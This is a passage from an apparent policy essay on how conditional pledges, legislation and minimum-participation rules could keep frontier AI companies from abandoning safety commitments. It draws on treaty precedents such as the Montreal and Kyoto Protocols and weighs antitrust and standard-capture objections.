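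A law that binds the five most conditional companies (those that need 9, 10, 10, 11 and 11) stops the decline at eleven adopters. After the single departure, each remaining company sees ten others, which is enough to keep every company that is still free to leave. Binding just the two that need 11 would have the same effect here. But if the other unconditional adopter left too, the number of adopters would stay at ten under the five-company law and fall to two under the two-company law.

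Choosing the wrong five companies makes the law much less effective. If it binds the five most willing of the eleven that remain, the other six leave and adoption ends at five. Legislators usually choose companies by size, as California did in SB 53, because size, unlike a company's threshold, is public. Because SB 53 lets companies write their own terms, they could still drop their firmest promises one by one while the number of frameworks stays the same.

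A company can respond only to a departure it notices. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would make developers more accountable, but competitors would also learn immediately when one of them had weakened a safeguard. If many companies have high thresholds for staying, better disclosure could speed up a reversal.

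### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A company can avoid the risk of going first by signing a pledge that binds nobody until a minimum number have joined. The sector of twelve companies described earlier stalled at two adopters because the thresholds ran 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 11. If a pledge in that sector took effect at four signatures, the companies with thresholds 0, 1, 3 and 3 could all sign safely, because each is willing to act alongside three others. The pledge would then come into force, the company with threshold 4 would join, and the rest would follow.

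A pledge that requires at least k signatures can take effect if at least k companies have thresholds of k − 1 or lower. In the sector that unravelled, no minimum from three to eleven meets this condition, assuming that companies need the same number of adopters to return as they needed to stay. Only a pledge requiring all twelve signatures would restore the safeguard, and it would give every company a veto.

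An organiser who does not know the thresholds could ask each company to state confidentially how many others must commit for it to commit too. The organiser would then announce the largest group in which every company's condition is met, and only that group would be bound. Companies might overstate what they need, as they might in an interview. If one company in the unravelled sector demanded twelve others, one more than the sector has, the two that need eleven could not join either, and the largest possible group would shrink from twelve to two.

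Treaties have used minimum participation requirements for decades. To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, needed eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect in January 1989. A minimum based on market share suits frontier AI, where a few companies matter much more than the rest.

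A high minimum for participation gives the last few participants a lot of power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required ratification by 55 parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with 36 percent, withdrew its support in 2001. The treaty then could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 percent. Russia ratified it only in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 listed countries and has never come into force.

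Anthropic's condition for expensive safeguards, like the test ban treaty, requires every relevant competitor to take part. If Karnofsky is right about the companies close behind the leaders, a voluntary pledge with that rule would never take effect. A pledge that required fewer participants might, but its signatories would have to accept that some competitors would stay out.

### Objections and replies

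Competition law is the most immediate obstacle. Competitors that agree to delay their products are restricting supply, which antitrust authorities normally treat as harmful to customers. A 2004 American law gives some protection to organisations that write standards, but not to the companies that take part in those organisations. Agreements on how to test a model are easier to defend than agreements on when to release one. Companies can ask the US Department of Justice to review a plan before they act on it, or ask legislators to impose the rule. A company can publish a conditional promise by itself without any agreement, although a regulator could still suspect rivals of using public statements to coordinate.

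A pledge may also lock in a poor standard before anyone knows what works. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's own early policy had this effect. The company worked hard to stop thieves from copying its models, and may have neglected less glamorous security measures that protect against many more threats. Organisers could limit a first pledge to safeguards that testers can measure often and give it an expiry date, but signatories could then leave whenever it expired. Letting signatories amend the rules by majority vote would avoid that, but companies would have to agree to rules they have not yet seen.

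Established companies may also write the standard to suit themselves. In 1971, for example, people connected to a leading manufacturer of boiler safety devices used their positions on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to obtain an official letter suggesting that a newcomer's device was unsafe. The manufacturer's salespeople then showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

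Open committees, independent appeals and exemptions for small firms reduce this danger, but a minimum based on market share still gives the largest companies bargaining power. They could demand weaker rules in return for their signatures. Organisers could set a minimum that the pledge can reach without these companies, but the pledge would then leave out the developers of the most capable models.
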